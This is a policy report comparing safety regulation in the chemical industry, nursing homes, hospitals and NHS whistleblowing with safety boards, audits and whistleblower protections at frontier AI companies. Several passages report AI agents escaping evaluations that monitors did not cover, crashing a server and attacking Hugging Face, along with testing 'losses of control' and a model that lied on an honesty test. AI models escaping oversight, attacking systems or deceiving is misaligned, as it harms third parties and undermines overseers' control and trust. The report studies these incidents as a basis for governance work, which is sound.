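Minovi, who campaigns for stronger rules, compares the programme's history to ping pong. The Obama administration strengthened it, the first Trump administration weakened it in 2019, and the Biden administration strengthened it again. A company that expects the next government to remove a watchdog's powers has little reason to change its practices, especially when the law gives it three years to comply. AI laws that phase in slowly would have the same problem.

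### Where management rules worked

The clearest gains came where companies could save money by acting. The planning laws led plants to make improvements that often paid for themselves, and Responsible Care, the industry's code, probably prevented some accidents that would have been expensive for its members. Where caution cost more than it saved, the code achieved little, and certifying companies' management systems made no visible difference.

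Outside pressure can change companies' incentives. Coglianese and Nash describe an EPA initiative that set water quality goals to clean up the Charles River in Boston. The river became much cleaner, but researchers credited a large part of the improvement to the inspections and enforcement that followed. Some companies that now have a good environmental reputation began to take environmental protection seriously only after the government had prosecuted or fined them. King and Lenox point to the nuclear industry's peer inspection body, which had the backing of a powerful regulator.

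In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King concludes that effective programmes use campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline their members, and that the more successful ones often have outsiders check compliance. The certification results suggest that the outsiders should check the harm itself wherever they can measure it. Coglianese and Nash would not rely mainly on management rules to protect the environment, because the benefits are too small and unreliable.

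### What accident rates can say about catastrophes

Accident statistics can help a government choose between ways of making companies attend to safety, but they are much less useful for studying disasters that almost never happen. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe each year. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had 23,780 annual records from individual plants, which would include two or three catastrophes, too few to tell whether Responsible Care had halved the risk. For an 80% chance of detecting that reduction at the usual 5% significance level, a study split evenly between members and other companies would need more than 900,000 records, or about 300 years of data from all 2,963 plants. A similar study of frontier AI would have only about a dozen companies to draw on.

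A regulator can count smaller accidents instead, but they must have the same causes as the disaster it fears. Elliott (2007) warns researchers to separate a safety system's effect on everyday injuries from its effect, if any, on catastrophic failures. A chemical leak that workers stop in time is a better warning of an explosion than a fall from a ladder. Similarly, OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control during testing are probably better evidence of the risk of a serious escape than a count of its models' wrong answers would be.

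The Massachusetts records also show how a reporting threshold can distort such a count. SB 53's threshold of injury or major property damage may likewise keep the state from learning of most near misses. If California lowered the threshold, the number of reported incidents would rise at first even if developers were becoming safer. To compare developers, officials would also need to know how much testing each one did.

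## Evidence from healthcare: nursing homes, hospital accreditation and staff who speak up

Results in healthcare are easier to measure than the risk of a chemical explosion or of a catastrophe caused by AI, because inspectors can see bedsores and hospitals treat enough patients for researchers to compare their death rates. But the people who first notice bad care, such as nurses and nursing home residents, usually have little power over the managers who could improve it. Several governments have tried to give these people more power, or have relied on outside inspectors to find what managers miss.

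### How inspectors influenced nursing homes

After proposing enforced self-regulation, John Braithwaite spent about two decades studying nursing homes. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) compares inspections in Australia, the United States and England. Its best data came from Australia, where 96% of the chief executives approached gave interviews and inspectors filled in questionnaires on 406 of the 410 homes in the sample.

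Australian inspectors' ratings of nursing homes agreed closely, at 0.93 to 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Homes' ratings of themselves also had a correlation of 0.88 with the state's ratings, so managers seem to have been more candid than the bankers who estimated their own risks. But the correlation would have been the same if every home had rated itself ten points too generously, because it shows only that the same homes scored high and low on both.

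Informal praise from inspectors seems to have helped, since homes whose managers received it tended to comply better two years later. Praise costs an agency almost nothing, so even a small effect would be worth having. But Braithwaite and his colleagues could not run a randomised trial, and inspectors may have praised managers who were already making improvements. A regulator of frontier AI would oversee too few companies to tell whether praise made any difference.

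### Ritualism in care plans and inspections

The sociologist Robert Merton described five ways people respond to a goal and the approved means of reaching it. They may accept both, reject both, replace both with their own, or keep the goal but find other means (innovation). The fifth response is ritualism, in which people stick to the means and lose sight of the goal. Braithwaite and colleagues came to see ritualism as the main obstacle to better care.

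They visited one American nursing home where staff had for three weeks given many residents their sleeping pills at eight in the morning instead of eight at night. A doctor and a pharmacist had signed blank medication sheets. After an earlier inspection, the home had to set goals in its residents' care plans, so it chose easy goals that it could meet without improving anyone's care. One resident was to "smoke in room only 3 days a week".

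The inspectors thought this home should probably close, but they took only weak action because a lawyer had recently given them a hard time in another case and they did not want to go through that again. This differs from capture, because the inspectors were worn out and had not come to sympathise with the home.

Money can also encourage ritualism. In the 1980s Illinois began paying nursing homes more when their quality improved. The scheme won an award from Harvard's Kennedy School, but Braithwaite and colleagues later judged it a major policy disaster. In the contest model described earlier, changing what the commercial side stands to gain wastes less effort than helping the cautious side. The Illinois scheme suggests that this advantage disappears if companies can earn the money by satisfying a measure without improving what it is supposed to measure.

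These problems could easily arise in AI. SB 53 already lets a developer set itself easy goals. An agency with the power to reject those goals would also need officials who could persist after a hard legal fight with a frontier developer, which can afford many more lawyers than a nursing home can.

### Residents and their advocates

Braithwaite and colleagues chose nursing homes partly because frail residents are among the hardest people to empower, so a method that gives them some influence should work for stronger groups too. They conclude that regulators can give residents this influence. Drawing mainly on English evidence, they also argue that several connected controls are more reliable than a single one. For example, an inspector whose warnings have no effect might enlist the local authority that pays for the residents' care.

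Advocates may also protect inspectors from capture. Ayres and Braithwaite, who used data from the nursing home research, distinguish three forms of capture and argue that one of them can benefit the public. For instance, an inspector who overlooks a trivial breach so that a manager will fix a serious one may look captured, even though the residents gain. A residents' group that can see the whole bargain is well placed to judge whether it helps residents.

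This is harder to arrange for AI. Nursing home residents experience the care themselves, and an inspector can ask them about it. People who might suffer from an AI-assisted cyberattack know nothing about the developer's tests, so their advocate would depend on the developer or the regulator for information.

Staff who know about a danger also need the power to act on it. In Texas, an assistant director of nursing recognised a care worker whose abusive behaviour she remembered from another home. She warned the managers, who ignored her, and the man later raped a resident.

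Large companies can also resist repeated warnings. Sheehy (2019), in *Bupa's nursing home scandal is more evidence of a deep crisis*, reports that 45 of the 72 Australian homes run by the healthcare company Bupa failed health and safety standards. Inspectors found a serious risk to residents in 22 of them. The government withheld funding from 13 and stopped them from taking new residents, but management had apparently not acted on months or years of critical reports. The good measurements in the earlier research therefore did not guarantee good care under a later regulator. A government that closed dozens of homes would also have to find the residents somewhere else to live.

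### Hospitals that choose their inspector

Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays only hospitals that meet federal health and safety requirements. A hospital can choose inspection by a state agency or pay a private accreditor to inspect it. If the accreditor approves the hospital, the government "deems" it to have met the requirements.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, must approve each accreditor's standards, and these must be at least as strict as its own. According to CMS (2026), nine approved accreditors inspect more than 9,000 healthcare providers a year. About three quarters of hospitals choose a private accreditor, and the largest, the Joint Commission, has more than 80% of the market.

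*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, BMJ, 2018) tested whether patients did better at accredited hospitals. The study examined 4.2 million admissions of older patients at 4,400 hospitals and adjusted for differences between the patients and between the hospitals.

| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
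| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of 5 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Accredited hospitals readmitted slightly fewer medical patients but got slightly worse ratings. The difference in deaths among medical patients was not statistically significant by the study's standard, which was strict because several outcomes were being tested. If the difference is real, it amounts to a worthwhile reduction of four deaths per thousand admissions. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better overall than those accredited by other organizations.

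The two groups were also very different. About 93% of the state-inspected hospitals had fewer than 100 beds, and most were rural, so the comparison depends heavily on the adjustments. The study compares private with public inspection, so it cannot show what would happen without either. Lam and colleagues add that competition, malpractice claims and insurers may push all hospitals to improve, whoever inspects them.

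Other research is more favourable to accreditation. Pellegrini (2019), in a column for the American College of Surgeons, counts 135 positive results among 170 published articles. He argues that researchers should study the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve. That is reasonable, but studying only those outcomes would favour the accreditors. A systematic review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* (2021), looked at patients' outcomes and found benefits in 15 studies and none in five. Several of the 15 compared hospitals by how well they complied with the standards. They suggest that the standards measure something important, but the well-run hospitals might have had fewer deaths even without accreditation.

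In *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals*, Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) compared patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals in the weeks before, during and after a surprise visit by the Joint Commission. Patients admitted during the week of the visit died at a lower rate, but as Lam and colleagues note, the death rate then returned to its previous level. Staff could evidently provide safer care for a week. An AI developer might also be unusually careful while outside evaluators are visiting, which is a reason to keep evaluators there permanently.

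### What accreditors missed, and who pays them

The government checks accreditors by sending state inspectors to some of the same hospitals. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, examined these checks in *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals* (2004). State inspectors checked 500 hospitals that the Joint Commission had inspected between 2000 and 2002. The commission had failed to identify 78% of the hospitals where they found serious deficiencies. AAPC, an association for medical coders, reports that the commission missed 169 of 241 such deficiencies, about half of them in the physical environment, including fire safety.

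According to American Medical News (2004), the Joint Commission replied that the hospitals complied with 98% of Medicare's requirements and that it had since changed its inspections. The 98% figure doesn't show that its inspections caught failures. If a hospital meets 98 of 100 requirements, an inspector who approved everything without looking would be right about those 98 and miss both failures.

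Hospitals pay the accreditors, and an accreditor that fails too many of them may lose customers. The Joint Commission was close to the industry in other ways. Representatives of hospitals and other healthcare groups dominated its board, and California Healthline's *Hospital Oversight* reports that the federal health department's inspector general had already criticised its "collegial" approach. All this gave inspectors little reason to look harder, but it doesn't prove that money made them lenient, since they may have been worse at spotting fire hazards.

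CMS has found similar conflicts since. Some accreditors sold consulting services to the hospitals and other providers they inspected, often just before the inspection. Some told providers the inspection date in advance, against CMS policy. Some providers kept their accreditation after the government had expelled them from Medicare or Medicaid over quality and safety.

In 2024 CMS proposed to ban accreditors from selling advice to a provider before its first inspection or in the year before a later one. The final rule, CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations* (2026), limits such consulting and will take effect in June 2027. Under the rule, government inspectors will also watch accreditors at work, and an accreditor with poor results must publish a correction plan. Hospitals will still choose and pay their accreditors.

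A government that let private auditors approve AI developers could copy these repeat inspections, and it could recheck every developer because there are so few. But it would need officials who can repeat a test of whether a model helps with a biological weapon. It would probably find too few missed dangers to calculate a failure rate like the GAO's, though even one could be a good reason to replace an auditor.

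### England's Freedom to Speak Up Guardians

In the late 2000s, poor care and high death rates came to light at Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire trust, a public care provider in England's National Health Service (NHS). *Openness in the NHS* reports that many employees had known about the problems. According to *Senior stakeholder views on policies to foster a culture of openness*, Sir Robert Francis, who led the public inquiry and a later review, found that staff did not speak up because they feared reprisals and believed nothing would change.

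Francis's 2015 review led to the creation of a Freedom to Speak Up Guardian in every trust. This is close to collibration, because the state created a role inside each organisation to support staff who were already worried about safety. A guardian hears concerns in confidence, passes them on, presses for a timely response and makes sure the person who raised them gets an answer. A National Guardian's Office trained the guardians, collected data on their cases and reviewed places where speaking up seemed to fail.

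But guardians cannot stop an unsafe treatment or overrule a manager, and they may have to challenge the trust that appoints them. When a Swedish safety delegate stopped a machine, delay cost the employer money. A guardian makes it easier to complain but puts no such financial pressure on the trust to respond. Staff also cannot earn a reward for coming forward, as Americans can for exposing Medicare fraud.

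### What a decade of guardians achieved

Staff used the new route. The National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report April 2025* (2026) shows that cases rose from 7,087 in 2017/18 to 38,158 in 2024/25. It is hard to know whether staff trusted the guardians more or had more to complain about. In the first half of 2025/26, only 17% of cases involved patient safety or quality, while 42% involved inappropriate attitudes and behaviour. About 74% of those who gave feedback said they would speak up again, but feedback covered fewer than a third of cases.

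The NHS's annual staff survey is a better guide because it also reaches people who never contacted a guardian. In 2025 about 71% of staff felt safe raising a concern about unsafe clinical practice, but only 55% were confident that their organisation would address it. These figures suggest that getting managers to act on concerns is now a bigger problem than getting staff to raise them. The combined score for speaking up fell to its lowest in five years, but there are no comparable hospitals without guardians, so the survey can't show whether things would have been worse if there were none.

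Guardians' resources varied widely. Jones, Maben and colleagues (2022) interviewed 87 guardians and studied six trusts in detail for *Implementation of 'Freedom to Speak Up Guardians'*. The trusts had only broad guidance and interpreted the role very differently. Years later, 37% of calls to the national office's support team still came from guardians who needed help in their role, often because they lacked time or support from senior leaders. Temporary staff had particular reason to keep quiet because they feared losing future shifts, and 60% of those surveyed felt they had no voice in the NHS.

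### The end of the national office

In July 2025 a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended giving the national office's responsibilities to healthcare providers and NHS England, the body that oversees the service. Its reason was that guardians were now established. The office closed on 30 June 2026, but the standard NHS contract still requires guardians in 2026/27, according to the National Guardian's Office's *Freedom to Speak Up Guardian role will remain* (2025).

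NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* sets out the new arrangements. NHS England provides the basic training and confidential advice, and the Care Quality Commission, which inspects healthcare providers, will check trusts' arrangements for guardians. The separate reviews of places where speaking up fails have ended. Trusts now submit the case data that their guardians used to submit, which gives the organisation staff are complaining about more control over the record.

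Some welcomed NHS England's greater authority, but others worried that guardians would hesitate to seek advice from a regulator. Patient Safety Learning (2026) cites experts who warned of a "chilling effect" on staff. It is too early to tell whether they were right, and the fall in the survey score came before the office closed. The closure shows how easily a government can weaken a watchdog without abolishing it. Dunsire had warned that a shift in the balance of power needs continuing attention, and after about ten years the state closed the separate body that provided it.

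An AI developer could appoint guardians cheaply, but it would find confidentiality harder to protect than a hospital trust does. The Royal Wolverhampton trust has more than 17,000 workers, while only a handful of people at an AI company may know about a particular test, so managers could guess who had complained. An AI researcher may also have only a prediction of harm to report, whereas a nurse can point to a patient who has already suffered.

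The staff survey may be easier to adapt than the guardians. A regulator could ask safety staff at every frontier developer whether they feel safe raising a concern and whether they expect managers to act on it. The regulator would have to protect their identities. In a team of twenty, one changed answer would move the result by five percentage points, but a large gap between the percentages answering yes to each question would still be a useful warning.

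## Safety teams and safety boards inside AI companies

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of an unsafe model, whereas the speak-up guardians in English hospitals can only press managers to act. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware made OpenAI promise that the committee would keep this power. This is probably the closest any government has come to collibration inside a frontier developer.

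### How safety advice reaches a release decision

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a new model needs. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendation. The Safety and Security Committee, whose members are directors, oversees the leaders' decisions and can overrule them. The advisory group's members come from several parts of the company, so some of them may want the model launched.

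OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers the company's legal duties under SB 53 and the EU code. Before OpenAI deploys a model, it must record why the remaining risks are acceptable, drawing on advice from the Safety Advisory Group and outside experts "as available and appropriate". A regulator checking whether OpenAI overrode that advice could start with this record.

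Other developers have kept the decision closer to management. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, in force in 2025, left it to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a co-founder. Google's framework of the same year assigned the equivalent review to internal councils. Neither framework gave anyone outside management a veto over a release.

### The conditions California and Delaware attached

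OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control over its business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could object because they supervise charities. After more than a year of review, both agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business, which became a public benefit corporation, and can appoint and remove its directors.

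Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's safety commitments. When the company's directors decide a safety or security question, they may consider only OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards or halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend every board meeting and receives the same information as the directors.

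The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree.

The agreements largely preserve powers the committee already had, as its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, acknowledged (O'Brien 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). OpenAI had announced in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release. But OpenAI could previously have changed those powers without telling anyone, and it must now notify California before any material change. Neither side can end the memorandum alone, and a San Francisco court can hear disputes over it.

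The attorneys general had the most influence while OpenAI still needed them not to object. Now that the restructuring is complete, they can ask questions and go to court, but they can no longer withhold approval. The later adjustments Dunsire advised will therefore be difficult.

The committee was also not very independent. In late 2025 it had four members, and all except Kolter were also directors of the company. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, wanted more independence, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

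### What the committee has done since

In 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release. Testifying in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed models many other times. He reported no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, calls this encouraging but points out that nobody outside knows when or why the committee used these powers. The delays may have lasted days or months, and some may have come before the states' agreements.

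According to the group's account of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by agents to a security evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later, before the attack on Hugging Face. None of these decisions was about releasing a model, so the committee's clearest power did not apply. Its approval right may have covered them, since the memorandum mentions model development as well as deployment, but OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the right. The company also has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier failures. The committee is overseeing the company's investigation.

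Its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. A part-time director who receives the same papers as the company's board could easily miss a problem that OpenAI's own staff had judged minor.

Both states also required that, within a year, a second director besides Kolter serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI first appointed two people who each run a company that is an OpenAI customer, but they sit on both boards. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, to its board and the committee. He may attend the company's board meetings but not vote, so his appointment appears to meet the condition, about seven weeks before the deadline.

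Christiano is unlikely to be a passive member. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and writes that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. Unlike Britain's outside directors in the 1990s, he seems willing to resist managers, but he is one member of a committee that meets in confidence. He asks the world to judge AI developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify, but the committee has so far disclosed very little for outsiders to check.

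### Anthropic's trust after the share offering

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust influences who runs the company but has no comparable power over a particular release. The directors it elects could replace a reckless chief executive. That might take months, though, and the company could release a model long before then.

| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
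|---|---|---|
| Main power | Require safeguards or halt a release | Elect a majority of the board |
| Members' ties to the company | Three of four were company directors in late 2025 | Trustees have no financial stake |
| Who could weaken it | The nonprofit's board, within limits agreed with two states | Founders and employees together |
| Advance warning to a state | Required | No known requirement |

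Because the founders kept a voting majority, new shareholders cannot easily force out directors they consider too cautious. But if Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, the trust is better protected against impatient investors than against the company's own leaders. If those leaders lose interest in safety, perhaps because a falling share price is costing them and their staff a lot of money, the trustees have no agreement with a state to fall back on.

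### Reorganisations, resignations and weaker promises

In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, less than a year after creating it. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company (Carrier Management, 2024). Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". His explanation is one person's account, though he had led the team.

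*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving in July 2026 as the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this, and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its new head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The Financial Times and OpenAI agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle these subjects.

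Moving safety researchers into the teams that train a model could help, because they may hear about problems sooner. But their manager may care more about research progress than safety, and there may be no separate team looking at all of the model's risks together.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 to draw attention to what he considered irresponsible AI development, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026). Florida has sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that it suppressed internal safety warnings about ChatGPT (Fortune, 2026), but no court has ruled on that allegation.

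Companies have also kept some of their stronger promises out of the documents that the law enforces. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework, which Gallagher says is much thinner than its voluntary one and lacks binding safeguards. Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* "watered-down" for similar reasons, including that it omits the commitment to stop development when a model reaches the Critical level. OpenAI says its older framework is still the foundation of its approach and the newer one is a public document focused on specific legal duties. But SB 53's penalties for breaking a framework apply only to the newer one.

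A clear promise can also fail. In August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher argues that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it works as an agent, as coding models often do.

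### The training pause of August 2026

OpenAI has also paused some training for safety reasons. On 7 August 2026 it determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety, and that its framework had committed it to pausing development at the Critical level.

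According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the pause delayed research and brought in new monitoring that uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The company also held back its largest planned training run but had restarted it by the end of the month. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* and described stronger safeguards for the model's release.

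But the framework was supposed to specify safeguards for Critical models before any model reached that level, and OpenAI had not updated it since April 2025. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company began rewriting it only as its models approached the threshold. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack, but that the attack had made them more urgent. The pause suggests that OpenAI can slow down, but the company has not said who ordered it, so it is unclear whether its safety staff can force a pause.

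One of OpenAI's new procedures may give safety teams more influence. The monitoring system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert is of the most serious kind, and the safety, security and research teams cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The activity then stays stopped while people argue, as a machine does when a Swedish safety delegate has switched it off.

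An AI agent can still do a lot in an hour. OpenAI's agents took more than 17,000 actions in their weekend attack on Hugging Face, or about 350 an hour if it lasted 48 hours. OpenAI can also relax its own procedure, which a Swedish employer could not do with the law. A government could require this kind of pause and let each company choose its monitoring system.

### Reporting overrides and naming an executive

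Braithwaite's duty to report overrides would be fairly easy to apply to OpenAI because its Safety Advisory Group already makes recommendations that leaders can reject. The law could require the head of the group to report every rejection to a state agency.

Leaders could still settle disagreements informally before the group makes a recommendation, or remove a persistent objector from the group by promoting them. The agency could require the group to keep its drafts and explain changes in its membership, but it would miss cases where the safety advice was wrong. In June, OpenAI's responders advised that stopping the evaluation was unnecessary, so managers had no objection to override.

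Another option is to make one executive legally responsible for safety and require that person to sign the risk assessment for each major model. This would make it harder for managers and safety staff to blame each other after an accident and give officials someone to question. Before August 2026, OpenAI had not publicly said which executive the leaders of its catastrophic-risk work report to.

The title alone would achieve little, as happened when banks appointed risk officers who had limited influence. A chief executive could choose someone who rarely objects, or divide the work so that the responsible executive never sees some of the evidence. Turnover is also a problem, because a successor cannot fairly answer for decisions made before taking the job. Heidecke, for example, announced his departure days before the attack on Hugging Face. The law could require a departing executive to give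 the regulator a signed list of unresolved concerns.

### Protecting budgets, access and contact with a regulator

A safety team needs computing power to test models, so managers can weaken the team by giving it too little, even if they never reject its advice. When OpenAI created the Superalignment team in 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite an estimate that the computing power used to train leading models grows by a factor of four to five each year. If a company's total supply grew as fast, a fixed amount that began as 20% of the total would be 4 to 5% after one year.

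A law could set the budget as a share of current computing power instead. But managers could then count ordinary product testing as safety work, or give the team its computing power only after the important decisions. The team would also need guaranteed access to unreleased models and incident records. California's memorandum already gives OpenAI's nonprofit a right to reasonable resources, but the nonprofit apparently lacks dedicated oversight staff, which suggests that someone has to insist on using such a right.

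Direct contact with a regulator would help safety staff whose managers ignore them. The memorandum gives California's attorney general quarterly meetings with the company's senior managers and twice-yearly meetings with members of a nonprofit committee on mission and strategy. It does not provide for meetings with the Safety and Security Committee or with safety staff. Regular private meetings with both would let officials compare their accounts with the managers'.

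Managers could respond by telling safety staff less or by having lawyers approve what staff prepare for the meetings. Staff who speak too freely may fear for their jobs. Even willing staff may write less frankly if they expect officials to read everything, a risk drug companies once warned the FDA about.

Regulators and AI companies also recruit from the same small group of experts. Christiano is a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models. Because of his new position on OpenAI's committee, he must recuse himself at the center from all matters involving OpenAI and from every model evaluation, so the government can no longer use his expertise for some of its most relevant work.

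### Internal audit

An internal auditor checks whether a company's controls work and reports directly to the board. Listed companies and banks commonly have internal auditors, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers have anyone checking their organisational controls as a whole. The EU code requires signatories to make someone responsible for assessing how they manage severe risks and reporting the results to the board, but lets them decide who does the work.

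Gomez and colleagues distinguish three subjects for an audit:

| Subject | Example of a question | How quickly the findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Do the tests reveal its dangerous abilities? | Quickly | High |
| The surrounding systems | Do monitoring and access controls work in practice? | More slowly | Medium |
| Decision-making | Can managers bypass a required approval? | Slowest | Low |

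An audit of the systems surrounding OpenAI's models might have helped before the Hugging Face attack. The company had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but they did not run on the evaluations from which the agents escaped. An auditor could have found that gap by comparing a list of evaluations with a list of what the monitors covered, without having to predict the attack.

The auditors could be employees, an outside firm or a mixture. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists, because the company can then limit who sees its most sensitive information. But managers could use those limits as an excuse to withhold evidence. They could also steer the auditors towards decision-making procedures, which are easy to check, and away from the models. An annual audit would have trouble keeping up with new models,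 since Gomez and colleagues put the average gap between major releases at about 110 days.

The board approves the audit plan, so a board that wants to avoid bad news can approve an undemanding one. A regulator could ask to see the plan and a list of every information request that managers refused.

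## Whistleblowers

Internal auditors and safety advisers depend on their company's directors to act on what they find. If the company doesn't act, an employee can take the information to a regulator, a court or the press. A government can encourage this by protecting or rewarding employees who speak out.

### The employee's choice

Suppose a researcher believes that their company is about to release a dangerous model. Speaking up makes sense to them if

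eV + aR > dL

V is what preventing the harm is worth to the researcher, and e is the chance that a report prevents it. R is any reward, and a is the chance of getting it. L is what the researcher could lose in pay, shares and future work, and d is the chance of losing it.

Suppose speaking up gives the researcher a 30% chance of losing $2 million, an expected loss of $600,000. With no reward and a 5% chance of preventing the harm, they will speak up only if preventing it is worth at least $12 million to them. A law that cuts the chance of loss to 10% lowers that figure to $4 million. An agency that acts on reports often enough to raise the chance of success to 15% has the same effect. The numbers are invented and few people would do this calculation, but the example illustrates why protection from dismissal may not be enough if nobody acts on the report.

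| Legal tool | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Ban on retaliation | Lowers d, the chance of loss |
| Anonymous reporting channel | Lowers d, if managers cannot guess who made the report |
| Ban on contracts that take shares away from critics | Lowers L, the size of the loss |
| Damages for a dismissed employee | Lowers L |
| A share of the fine or of recovered money | Raises R, the reward |
| An agency with the power and staff to act | Raises e, the chance of preventing harm |

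### Who exposes corporate fraud

Employees often come across evidence of wrongdoing in their ordinary work, while outsiders have to search for it. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, reading roughly 800 news articles on each to find out who first exposed it. Of the frauds revealed by someone other than the company itself, employees exposed 17%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

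Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues attribute the difference to money. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep 15 to 30% of the money recovered, and the government pays for much of American healthcare. The difference remained after they allowed for two other explanations, that healthcare is a regulated industry and that its staff may work closer to senior managers. But employees exposed only 27 of the frauds in all, so a few more or fewer would change these percentages a lot.

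"Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" found no sign that job protection helped. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees who reported fraud at listed companies, the share of frauds exposed by employees fell from 18% to 13%. This is weak evidence, because the auditors' share rose from 6% to 24%, which would lower the employees' share even if they exposed as many frauds as before. Still, a law that protects someone's present job does little to stop future employers from refusing to hire them. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said their company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their work.

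### Whether rewards work

*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) covers over 5,000 False Claims Act lawsuits from 1994 to 2012. Three appeals court rulings made these lawsuits more rewarding for whistleblowers in some parts of the country, at different times, so the paper compares courts that had to follow a ruling with courts that did not. Larger rewards brought 6.9% more lawsuits. The government also spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case, and slightly more cases ended in a settlement, which is some evidence against critics' expectation that the extra cases would be weak.

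Businesses also object that rewards tempt staff to bypass internal channels, where the company might fix a problem sooner. The Institute for Legal Reform's *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020) would limit any award to $15 million, and to 10% of the recovery for people who sue without first reporting internally. Dey and colleagues found that larger rewards did not reduce the proportion of whistleblowers who had complained internally first, though the researchers could study only complaints that ended in a lawsuit. According to the whistleblowers, their companies opened an internal investigation in 6% of cases. That figure probably understates how well internal channels work, because people whose complaints led to action had less reason to sue.

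The same study suggests that whistleblowers lose less than Dyck and colleagues' cases imply. Their income was up to $6,500 a year lower than that of similar colleagues, while they could expect a reward of about $140,000. However, the researchers estimated each person's income from the typical income in their neighbourhood, so someone who lost a large salary but kept their house would appear to have lost nothing.

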